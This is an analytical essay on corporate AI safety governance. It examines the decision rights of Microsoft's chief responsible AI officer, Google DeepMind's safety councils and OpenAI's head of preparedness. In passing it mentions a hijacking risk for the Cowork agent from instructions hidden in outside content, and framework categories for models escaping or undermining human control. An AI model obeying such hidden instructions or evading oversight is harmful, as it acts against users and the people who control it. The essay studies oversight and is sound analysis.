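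### Promises and changes

A company can announce a concession without carrying it out. Nike's code of conduct in 1999 was an announcement. Over the next five years, the company audited its factories more than 600 times, which took effort, but audits don't by themselves improve working conditions.

A withdrawn proposal is evidence only that the company announced a change. *Who Withdraws Shareholder Proposals and Does It Matter?* warns that managers may offer symbolic changes, different from the ones the sponsor asked for, that are just enough to get the proposal withdrawn. A company that did this every time would get a perfect receptivity score. The article found that sponsors withdrew more than 20% of all American proposals between 1997 and 2009, and that they withdrew social responsibility proposals relatively more often than corporate governance proposals.

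Companies may nevertheless keep most of their promises, at least on climate. Ceres (2024) followed up on commitments that companies had made after 2021 climate proposals that the sponsor withdrew or a majority of shareholders supported. By July 2024, the companies had implemented most of these commitments. However, Ceres advocates shareholder action on climate, so it has an interest in showing that such action works. The companies also made these commitments when pressure to act on climate was unusually strong, and they might keep fewer of the promises they make under weaker pressure.

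Ceres's result doesn't show whether officers helped companies keep their word. The nearest evidence is about boards. Yu studied S&P 1500 companies from 2010 to 2018 and found that having women on the board partly explained the link between withdrawn environmental proposals and later environmental performance. Women directors who also held powerful executive positions made no difference. *Corporate Social Responsibility Committee*, using worldwide data, found that companies' environmental and social outcomes improved after they created such a committee. That conflicts with the flat ratings in the American sample, perhaps because the two studies used different measures and covered different countries. Even where outcomes improved, a company may not have done what it had promised activists.

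An officer may matter more after a company makes a promise to activists than before. The chief executive, the general counsel or the board often decides whether to settle, and the officer may only advise them. Afterward, someone has to find out what the company is doing now, persuade other departments to change it and report on progress, which is close to a CSO's ordinary job. If the officer publishes progress figures, activists can see when a promise has stalled and resubmit their proposal.

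## What can Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer stop?

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, leads the office that sets the company's rules for responsible AI and reviews the products most likely to do serious harm. But the company's governance documents don't give her a veto. For Microsoft's most advanced models, they leave the final decision to unnamed "Executive Officers".

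### The office and the people above it

Crampton was lead counsel to Microsoft's responsible AI advisory committee before setting up the Office of Responsible AI. The office is now part of the Trusted Technology Group, which also took in a team responsible for privacy, safety and regulation. GeekWire reported that Teresa Hutson would lead the new group, and later that Jenny Lay-Flurrie, previously the chief accessibility officer, had led it since February 2026. Lay-Flurrie still held the job on October 27, 2026, the date of a signed post on Microsoft's policy blog.

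The group also covers accessibility, digital safety, privacy, enterprise resilience and responsible business practices. GeekWire places accessibility within Microsoft's Corporate, External and Legal Affairs organization, so Crampton's office is probably there too. If so, she is in a similar position to the growing share of CSOs who report through the legal department.

The main body above the office is the Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI, lead the council. Its members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business, including engineering and sales. Crampton was a vice president in 2024, according to a UN Global Compact speaker profile. At Microsoft, that rank is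 normally one step below corporate vice president.

Council members can order changes in their own divisions. But many are also responsible for products or sales, and Scott is in charge of the technology that the office reviews. If Crampton took a dispute to the Council, she would be asking people with their own launches to delay a colleague's launch.

Microsoft's responsible AI leaders also meet regularly with the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. These meetings keep directors informed of progress and bring responsible AI into discussions of strategy and risk. Nothing in Microsoft's description suggests that the committee approves or blocks individual products.

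### How Copilot Cowork got through review

Copilot Cowork is much like the email assistant that the imaginary companies Alder and Birch wanted to release. A user describes a task, and Cowork carries it out by sending emails, scheduling meetings or managing a calendar.

At Microsoft, a team with a new generative AI product starts by answering a short set of factual questions. An automated system uses the answers to send the team the requirements that fit the product's level of risk. This lets people with no background in AI ethics get started, but the result depends on how accurately they answer, so Microsoft has added quality checks. The system should also reach people like the product managers whom Ali and colleagues contacted, most of whom had never heard of an AI ethics team at their company.

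Some products also need a Sensitive Uses review, in which the Office of Responsible AI works with the product team. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- seriously affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that decides who gets health care first could
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alert in a factory could
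- restrict human rights, as cameras that analyze crowds in public places could

Cowork qualified because it can act on a user's behalf, although Microsoft doesn't say which of these criteria it met. The Sensitive Uses team and the company's AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find their weaknesses, identified the main risks. One was that instructions hidden in outside content could hijack the agent, the flaw that testers found at Alder and Birch. Cowork's own developers then ran the evaluations. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" but gives no failure rate and doesn't say what it compared the results with.

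The developers also added safeguards to Cowork. It asks the user before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions, and it warns about suspected hidden instructions. It also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft released Cowork through an early-access program in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

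It is hard to tell what difference the review made. Microsoft's case study doesn't separate the safeguards that Crampton's office asked for from those the developers had already planned, or identify who approved the release. The published procedure doesn't show whether Microsoft would have delayed the release if the office had wanted five more weeks, as Birch's officer did.

Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using people's health records and data from wearable devices, went through the same kind of review. One concern was that users leave out important details, such as a recent long flight when they ask about calf pain. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and in May 2026 Microsoft released it only to selected American adults. A reviewer without a veto may have the most influence over limited releases like this one, because the product team gives up much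 less than it would if the release were refused.

### More than 450 sensitive cases a year

From July 2025 to June 2026, the Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450 cases, nearly a quarter of all it has handled since 2019. More than 30% involved AI agents or other systems that act with some autonomy, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers. Over the same period, Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features.

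That works out to about nine sensitive cases and 48 generative AI reviews a week. In its account of these reviews, Microsoft does not say how many products it refused, delayed or changed. It also calls the 450 cases both "submissions" and "reviews", so the total may combine brief checks with months of work.

A count of refusals is a poor measure of an officer's authority. It would be more useful to know how often the office set conditions and how often teams met them before release.

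The Council meets quarterly and can't decide most cases, because more than 110 sensitive cases and about 600 generative AI reviews go through between meetings. The office and the product divisions must settle nearly all of these themselves, and Microsoft doesn't explain in its account what happens when they disagree.

Crampton may have more influence through rules than through individual reviews, because with a rule in place her office doesn't have to win the same argument at every launch. Over the past year, more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook. It now requires teams to keep chatbots from acting too much like people and to help users avoid becoming emotionally entangled with them.

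In 2025 the office also began giving early guidance on new AI abilities that formal policy may not yet cover, such as remembering past conversations. Product teams will probably find this advice easier to follow than an objection just before launch.

### Who decides on a dangerous model?

The current version of Microsoft's safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), covers five AI abilities that could threaten national security or public safety: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; carrying out major cyberattacks; doing expert-level work autonomously; escaping human control; and manipulating people at scale.

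Microsoft first runs general tests, such as tests of scientific reasoning, on its most advanced models. It then examines any model with frontier capabilities more closely, and evaluators rate the model's risk for each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical. A model would count as high risk if, for example, it meaningfully helped someone with a science education make and deliver a known biological weapon.

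A model rated high or critical needs further review, and its safeguards must lower the rating to medium or low before release. If they can't, Microsoft has committed to pausing development and deployment.

Applying this rule requires someone to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive the test results and a recommendation to deploy. The people recommending deployment must argue that the remaining risk is medium or low, that the model's benefits outweigh this risk, and that the safeguards allow secure deployment. The Executive Officers make the final decision, and they must also judge whether those people made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do.

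Smith and Scott are the obvious candidates for this role because they lead the Council. The framework doesn't define "executive officer", but American securities rules use the term for the few people who make a company's policy, which would probably exclude Crampton. The framework also doesn't restrict who the Executive Officers can delegate the decision to, so they could choose Crampton or someone who wants the model released.

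The only power the framework gives the chief responsible AI officer by title is to review updates to Microsoft's practices before the company adopts them. It doesn't require the company to get her approval. It also doesn't require executives who reject a warning to explain why in writing to the board, as Birch's chief executive had to. But the framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight, and employees can report concerns anonymously.

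Microsoft has not yet set thresholds in its framework for loss of control or manipulation, so nobody at the company can point to a level at which either risk should stop a release. The framework also applies mainly to models that Microsoft develops or substantially retrains. For products that use other companies' models, Crampton's office has to rely more on the ordinary product reviews.

### Facial analysis, layoffs and a test in India

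In June 2022 Microsoft restricted technology it was already selling. It ended general access to tools that were supposed to read emotions from people's faces or estimate their age and gender, and made customers apply to use its facial recognition. Crampton announced the restrictions along with a new version of the Responsible AI Standard. This is good evidence that Microsoft can use its rules to take a product away from paying customers, but it doesn't show whether Crampton could have done so against the wishes of the product's managers.

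In March 2023, as Microsoft was rushing to add OpenAI's models to its products, it laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. Crampton's office, which was separate, survived, and Microsoft said it had increased the number of people doing responsible AI work elsewhere. In May, Crampton listed bringing in new talent as a priority for the responsible AI program, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Said To Be Hiring for 'Responsible AI' Efforts* (2023). Even if new staff in other departments matched the team's numbers, they could not replace the working relationships its members had built with designers.

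A more direct failure involved the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's technology. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He said that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4 without the board's prior review, but said the board had approved them afterward.

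On paper, the board's right to approve releases was stronger than anything the framework gives Crampton, but the test went ahead anyway. Such a right works only if something prevents a launch without approval, such as a technical lock that engineers can't remove alone. Approval after the fact is a much weaker check, because the product has already reached users. The 2026 framework doesn't mention the board.

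### Crampton's authority on the five tests

In this table, "not stated" means the answer is missing from the framework and from Microsoft's account of how it governs AI. Microsoft may have published it elsewhere.

| Test | Chief responsible AI officer at Microsoft |
|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Not stated |
| Reporting line | Her office is in the Trusted Technology Group under Lay-Flurrie; her own manager is not stated |
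| Decision right | Reviews updates under the safety framework; her office reviews sensitive uses; a right to block is not stated |
| Resources | Budget and staff not stated |
| Access to the board | Responsible AI leaders regularly meet a board committee; a right to contact it independently is not stated |

The missing staff figure matters because it would show how much time reviewers have for each sensitive case. With this number of cases, ten full-time reviewers could spend more than a working week on each, while three would have less than two days and would probably depend heavily on what the product team told them.

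Crampton appears to have more authority than Alder's officer, who could only send a memo to the head of product. Microsoft has built review into its release process, and two of its most senior executives lead the Council that oversees the work. But Birch's officer was powerful because the product waited if she didn't sign. To show that Crampton has similar power, Microsoft would have to disclose whether a product waits when a Sensitive Uses review ends in disagreement, who can release it anyway, and whether that person has to tell the board.

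## Who decides on safety at Google and Google DeepMind?

Google divides the job of a responsible AI executive among several people and councils. At Google DeepMind, the division that builds the company's most advanced models, the Launch Review forum approves model releases, but Google's description of the forum doesn't name its members. The company's safety framework is even vaguer and leaves the final decision on a dangerous model to "the appropriate governance function".

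### The councils and who leads them

| Body | Led by | Role | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum, Google DeepMind | Not stated | Approves model releases | February 2026 |
| Responsibility and Safety Council, Google DeepMind | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles; advises teams | March 2026 |
| AGI Safety Council, Google DeepMind | Shane Legg | Works on extreme risks from future AI; recommends safety measures | March 2026 |
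| AGI Futures Council, Google and its parent company, Alphabet | Not stated | Advises management and the board on long-term risks and opportunities | February 2026 |

Of these four, only the Launch Review forum has a stated power of approval. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), it handles models, while applications built on those models go through central risk reviews and separate launch forums.

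Google DeepMind's two safety councils mainly advise. Ibrahim is the division's chief operating officer and King is its vice president for responsibility, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. Legg, a co-founder, is its chief scientist for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks). Legg's council had at least some staff support in 2024, when a Google DeepMind job advertisement, *AGI Safety Manager*, listed managing the council's operation among the duties.

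Anca Dragan took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in 2024. She, King and Four Flynn signed *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, the September 2025 announcement of a new safety framework. In the wider company, Laurie Richardson was vice president for trust and safety in February 2026. Google's *Featured authors* lists Kent Walker as president of global affairs and James Manyika as senior vice president for research, labs, technology and society.

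The people above the councils changed in 2026. Demis Hassabis, who had run Google DeepMind since co-founding it, became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that the new role would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of AGI. Koray Kavukcuoglu is now the division's senior vice president and Google's chief AI architect. The council chairs may have changed too, since the information on who they are dates from March.

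### From test to release

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) came out in April and was still the latest version in July, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*. The framework's main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. A model would reach one if, for example, it gave people with modest resources enough help with a biological attack to increase expected harm on a severe scale. The April version also has lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm.

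A new model goes through these steps:

1. Before the first release outside Google, testers compare the model's abilities with the levels.
2. If the model reaches none of them, Google treats its risk as acceptable.
3. If it reaches one, staff develop safeguards, test them and assess the risk that remains. For a critical level they also write a safety case, which is an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.
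4. Release follows "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable".

The fourth step gives someone the power to block a release. For models that could accelerate AI research or undermine human control, the step also covers high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating AI research. An officer who could act only at public launch would be too late to prevent harm from these internal uses.

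But whoever has this power also has wide discretion. They can consider what competitors have released, because a new model adds little risk if equally capable ones with weak safeguards are available. This is reasonable for any single decision, but across the industry it means one company's careless launch makes the next company's launch easier to approve.

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, went through an earlier version of this process. Google's own testers and outside specialists examined the model, and the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the results. The model solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges in an older set but none of 13 in a newer set from start to finish. These results reached an alert threshold, which is meant to signal that a model may soon reach a critical level, but Google concluded that the model had not reached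 the critical level.

The outside specialists chose their own methods, though they tested a similar earlier version of the model. Google checked their findings against its own and used them in its decision about deployment. It then reported that "we deemed Gemini 3 Pro was acceptable for deployment", but did not say who "we" were.

Nobody had to approve a safety case for Gemini 3 Pro, because Google judged that the model was below every critical level. That judgment was the most important decision, but the framework doesn't assign it to any council or officer. For biological and similar weapons, Google describes it as a holistic judgment led by experts. If Google can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies safeguards as though the model had.

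Whoever writes the thresholds also has a lot of power over releases. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for these weapons, and at first Google couldn't rule out that it had reached the critical level. In September 2025 Google redefined that level to focus on expected real-world harm. Gemini 3 Pro then fell below the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on another. The new definition may well measure danger better, but a change like this can affect more releases than any single veto. Google promises only that "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review updates to the framework.

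### How the councils' names disappeared

Google used to be more specific. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) required a response plan for any model that reached an alert threshold, and governance bodies had to review and approve the plan. It gave three examples of these bodies: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Trust & Compliance Council in the wider company. The list used "and/or", so one council's approval could have been enough. The AGI Safety Council also had to periodically review how Google was carrying out the framework.

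The earlier version gave no individual the right to decide, but it named councils that outsiders could ask about. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published seven months later, named none of them. It also dropped the requirement that someone approve the response plan, and the statement that such a plan might pause a model's release or further development.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks while the February rules, which required the councils' approval, were in force. Gemini 3 Pro reached the threshold for the same risk after Google had dropped that requirement. The councils may have approved the plan for Gemini 3 Pro anyway, but the framework no longer required Google to ask them.

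In April 2026 Google added a short section on governance to its Frontier Safety Framework. The section describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". It mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a procedure for escalating disputes, but not who carries out the reviews or who has the final say in a dispute. A commentary on the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

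Companies reorganize often, and Google may have chosen the general phrase "appropriate governance function" to avoid rewriting the framework every time a committee changes its name. The Launch Review forum is the most likely candidate, since it approves model releases, but Google doesn't equate the two in the framework.

### Two weeks for Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 4 Argon is the clearest recent case of a restricted release. Google first released the model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to keep hackers from misusing it, Hürriyet Daily News reported on October 1, 2026. Google also gave the US government early access. On October 13, Google opened the model to everyone, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

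For about two weeks, Google kept a finished model from most of its customers and gave safety as the reason. This is better evidence of caution than a policy document, because the company gave up sales and publicity, at least briefly. It is much weaker evidence that a safety council has power. Kavukcuoglu, who explained the need for a "phased approach", is in charge of the technology and has strong reasons to want it released. A council may have insisted on the restriction, or he may have chosen it himself.

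Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa signed the accompanying post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, on the day of the general release. Signing it publicly associated them with the safety work, but it doesn't mean that either could have delayed the model by a month.

### From Project Maven to the 2025 principles

Google created its first review bodies in response to a 2018 protest by thousands of its employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used Google's AI to analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published its AI Principles, which included a list of uses it would not pursue, such as weapons. It then set up three levels of review. A responsible innovation team made the first assessment, senior experts gave advice, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases.

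These bodies did stop some projects. In December 2018 Walker reported more than 100 reviews and said Google would hold off on selling general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through the policy questions. Reuters reported in 2021 that the company's cloud division had turned down a financial firm's request for help deciding whom to lend to, after weeks of internal discussion about bias. In both cases the reviewers were deciding whether to start selling something, which is easier than holding back a flagship model that competitors are racing to match.

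In March 2019 Walker announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. The Verge (2019) thought Google wanted people to see it as a kind of independent watchdog. Employees objected to one member, the head of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of the foundation's positions on transgender people and immigration. They also objected to another member's links to military drones. The council could advise Google but had no protection from the company, which dissolved it after about ten days.

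The leaders of Google's ethical AI research team weren't protected either. In December 2020, co-lead Timnit Gebru left after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. Gebru said Google had fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later it fired the other co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, who had openly criticized its treatment of Gebru. Google said Mitchell had broken its rules by moving confidential files out of the company. The two women led a research group and had no formal power over products, so their departures reveal little about Google's product reviews. But other staff would have learned from the departures that expertise and a public reputation don't prevent dismissal.

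Google has since moved its responsible AI staff several times. In January 2024 Wired reported that Google was breaking up the responsible innovation team that had handled the first stage of review. That April Pichai moved the responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind, to be closer to where the company builds its models, and moved other responsibility teams into trust and safety. The move to DeepMind should help researchers find problems earlier, but it also puts them under the same leaders as the people whose models they study. Each reorganization can break up working relationships.

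On February 4, 2025, the day it published version 2.0 of the framework, Google also revised its AI Principles, removing the list of uses it would not pursue. The new principles commit the company to human oversight, to respect for international law and human rights, and to considering whether a project's likely benefits substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks. A junior reviewer who objects to a weapons project can no longer point to a rule forbidding it and must instead argue that its benefits don't substantially outweigh its risks, usually against more senior people with better figures. The revision also weakened a tool of the Responsibility and Safety Council, which still measures projects against the principles.

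### Several checks, or nobody to hold responsible

Sharing the job has advantages. A company can replace a single officer with someone more agreeable, but a council can continue if it loses a member. Legg's council can concentrate on extreme future risks while Ibrahim and King's deals with current projects. One of the second council's co-chairs is also a chief operating officer, who can get other managers to act. Kalev and colleagues' study of diversity committees gives this approach some support.

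Several councils are a better check than one only if each can notice what the others missed. Suppose three councils each overlook a serious danger 30% of the time. If they investigate separately, all three will overlook it about 3% of the time (0.3^3). But if they all read the same test report, and the danger is missing from it, they will all overlook it, and the figure stays close to 30%. Google's councils may be closer to the second case. According to *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), they help guide an evaluation process that the safety and responsibility teams run. They therefore probably rely on much the same results.

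The arrangement also makes it difficult to assign blame. If a Google model helped someone carry out a major cyberattack, the testers could say that they had reported its abilities accurately, the advisory councils that they had only advised, and the forum that it had followed the experts, and all of them might be right. An outsider couldn't tell whether anyone had objected, and a late safety report would make the decision even harder to check. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes a dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro that was partly about such a delay.

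These problems come more from keeping the group's work private than from having a group decide. A council can be accountable if people know who sits on it, what it must approve and how it voted. Judging by the banks' risk committees, how often it meets probably matters too, but Google's descriptions of its councils omit the number of meetings.

### Google on the five tests

"Not stated" in this table means that the answer is missing from the framework and from Google's descriptions of the councils.

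| Test | Google and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Not stated for any council or officer |
| Reporting line | Not stated; one council's co-chair is Google DeepMind's chief operating officer |
| Decision right | The Launch Review forum approves model releases; an unnamed "governance function" must accept the risk of a model that reaches a threshold; the two safety councils advise |
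| Resources | Budget, staff and computing power not stated |
| Access to the board | Some Alphabet directors sit on the AGI Futures Council; a right for safety officers to contact the board independently is not stated |

The formal decision right is stronger than Crampton's, because a body at Google has to approve a model before its release. Its strength in practice depends on who sits on the Launch Review forum. If King or Dragan has a vote there and a single objection can stop a launch, Google is close to the imaginary company Birch, where the product waits until the officer signs. If the members are mostly the executives who build and sell Gemini, the business is approving its own product, and the safety staff are in much the same position as Alder's officer with the memo.

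## What could OpenAI's head of preparedness decide?

OpenAI's head of preparedness ran the team that tested new models for catastrophic risks, but could not approve or block a launch. OpenAI's rules leave that decision to chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates, and allow the board to reverse it. Three people have held the post since 2023, none of them for a full year, and it is unclear whether OpenAI still has a head of preparedness.

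### From test results to a launch

The rules are in the second version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). It covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping someone with basic scientific training create a known biological threat. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, for example by breaking into well-defended computer systems with no human guiding it. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

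Staff test each new model and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model needs safeguards, they also write a Safeguards Report on how well those safeguards work. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards if it finds the current ones inadequate. The chief executive or a designee then accepts or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can demand reports about them.

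The Safety Advisory Group has a good deal of control over the evidence but much less over the outcome. It decides whether the framework applies in doubtful cases, approves the harm scenarios that the tests are based on, and can order deeper investigations. But company leadership appoints its members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. OpenAI also specifies that the group has no ability to "filibuster", so leadership can decide without consulting it.

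Suppose a head of preparedness believes a model has reached the Critical threshold, and the chief executive wants to release it next week. The head can put the evidence in the report and argue the case to the Safety Advisory Group. If the group agrees, it recommends holding the model back. If the chief executive rejects that recommendation, the launch goes ahead unless the board steps in.

Unlike Birch's chief executive, OpenAI's would not have to explain in writing to the board why they overruled the group. But OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, let employees request a summary of it, and publish its own reasons for major releases. A chief executive who expected these records to become public might hesitate to overrule the group.

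The board is the only body that can stop a launch the chief executive wants. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the Safety and Security Committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The committee can use this power only if it learns of a dispute in time, and under the framework its reports come from company leadership, whose decisions it is supposed to check.

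The standard for release also leaves a lot to judgment. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version, objected that OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that they do. OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first conclude that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Google's rules also take competitors' releases into account, but OpenAI's conditions are more specific.

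### How the team dropped out of the rules

The preparedness team had a clearer role in the first version of the framework, which OpenAI (2023) published in December. The team ran the evaluations, kept a scorecard of each model's risks and sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, company leadership and the board. The chief executive had the final say, so the head of preparedness could not block a launch then either. But the monthly report let the team reach directors without waiting for them to ask.

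The 2025 version has no such report and doesn't mention a head of preparedness. It refers only to "the safety organization leader", who helps the Safety Advisory Group oversee the framework. It also replaced the simple 2023 rule that OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or lower after it added safeguards, and would continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower. OpenAI now calls it a flawed approach to rerun the same tests on a model with its safeguards in place, and prefers to assess each safeguard thoroughly. That may well be better science, but it means a head of preparedness can no longer point to a score that decides whether OpenAI can release a model or keep developing it.

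In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same name as Microsoft's. It is meant to show how OpenAI complies with new AI laws in California and the European Union, and in it OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The section on who is responsible for managing risk lists two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU, but no individual officer. The document refers readers to the 2025 Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases.

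The head of preparedness appears once in the new document, in a list of people who may propose changes to it. The list also includes the heads of safety systems, information security, compliance and legal affairs. The legal department oversees the process, and material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of the Irish company. Neither of these two frameworks gives the head of preparedness any other power by title.

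On August 18, 2026, OpenAI promised another revision of the Preparedness Framework. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the revision would bring together its safeguards across training and release. The existing document dated largely from 2023, when the risks were still theoretical, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

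The rewrite does not appear to have come out by late November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, further describes the company's safeguards but is not a new version of the framework. On September 28, OpenAI published early guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and said it was still working on a framework to put them into practice. It wants structured safety documentation to be a condition for continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. This could create a new decision right, since somebody would have to judge whether the documentation was good enough.

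The delay matters because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra, a model it was developing in the summer of 2026, reached it before the update.

### Three heads in less than three years

OpenAI created the preparedness team in October 2023 under Aleksander Mądry, an MIT computer scientist. The periods below are approximate.

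| Head of preparedness | Period | Length | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | October 2023 to July 2024 | 9 months | OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Summer 2024 to spring 2025 | 8 months | Took another job at OpenAI |
| Nobody | Spring 2025 to February 2026 | 10 months | OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025 |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | 5 to 6 months | Moved to work on self-improving AI |

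OpenAI had a head of preparedness for about 23 of the 33 months from October 2023 to July 2026. The average stay was just under eight months, shorter than one term on the Safety Advisory Group. By comparison, most CSOs in Deloitte's survey had been in their post for at least two years.

The advertisement offered $555,000 a year plus equity, well above the most common base salary for a CSO. Ellul and Yerramilli treated high pay as a sign of a bank risk officer's power, but OpenAI's offer may have more to do with the market for AI specialists, who are highly paid whether or not they work on safety.

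Safety testing continued while the post was empty. In June 2025, OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards because its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was responsible for some of this work, and his role included the preparedness evaluations, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The company could evidently manage without a head of preparedness for a while, but it's harder to tell what it lost, because we can't know what objections someone in the post might have raised.

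All three holders stayed at OpenAI after leaving the post. A company can therefore replace its head of preparedness without dismissing anyone, and a rule that protected the head only from dismissal would not have covered these moves.

### Disbanded or reorganized?

OpenAI reorganized its safety work twice in the summer of 2026. On July 10, Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving and that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had announced the change in a memo to staff. Stan wrote that Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement.

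In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and had leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to "Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Both accounts are in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which the outlet corrected on August 18 to include the denial. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

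Neither side disputes that different people now handle different risks, but they disagree about whether people who do the same work under Jain still count as a preparedness team. OpenAI didn't identify a head of preparedness in its statement, and Scandinaro had already moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI.

The latest clear information on who holds these posts is also from August 18. By then, Jain's title had changed from "interim head of safety systems" to "head of safety", but OpenAI didn't say whether the appointment was permanent. Glaese's position dates from July. The company does not appear to have named a new head of preparedness since.

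Specialists who work close to a model's developers may find problems sooner, which is an advantage of both the new structure and Google's move of its responsible AI researchers into DeepMind. The Next Web raised the concern that no single team now has an overall view, but OpenAI says Jain receives reports on all three risks, and under the framework test results still go to the Safety Advisory Group.

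The more serious problem, as at Google DeepMind, is the reporting line. Glaese oversees both research and safety, so granting a request from the safety staff to stop a training run would delay research she is responsible for. She previously led OpenAI's work on alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), so she may take such requests seriously. Her successor would face the same conflict and might have a different background.

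OpenAI has broken up safety teams before. In 2024, it dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI. Fortune had reported that this team never received the computing power the company promised it, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. OpenAI disbanded its AGI readiness team later that year and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, left in July, as did Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of AI safety teams. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

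Some of this turnover is unrelated to safety. Business Insider counted 12 executives who had left OpenAI by mid-August, including the heads of its revenue and applications businesses. The company was streamlining before selling shares to the public.

### OpenAI on the five tests

"Not stated" here means that the answer is missing from both frameworks and from OpenAI's public statements about the reorganization.

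| Test | Head of preparedness and related bodies at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Not stated for the head; leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group |
| Reporting line | Not stated for the head; the leaders for each risk report to Jain (August 2026), and the safety teams to Glaese (July 2026) |
| Decision right | The head may propose changes to one framework; the Safety Advisory Group recommends; the chief executive or a designee decides; the board can reverse |
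| Resources | Budget and staff not stated; the chief executive or a designee allocates resources |
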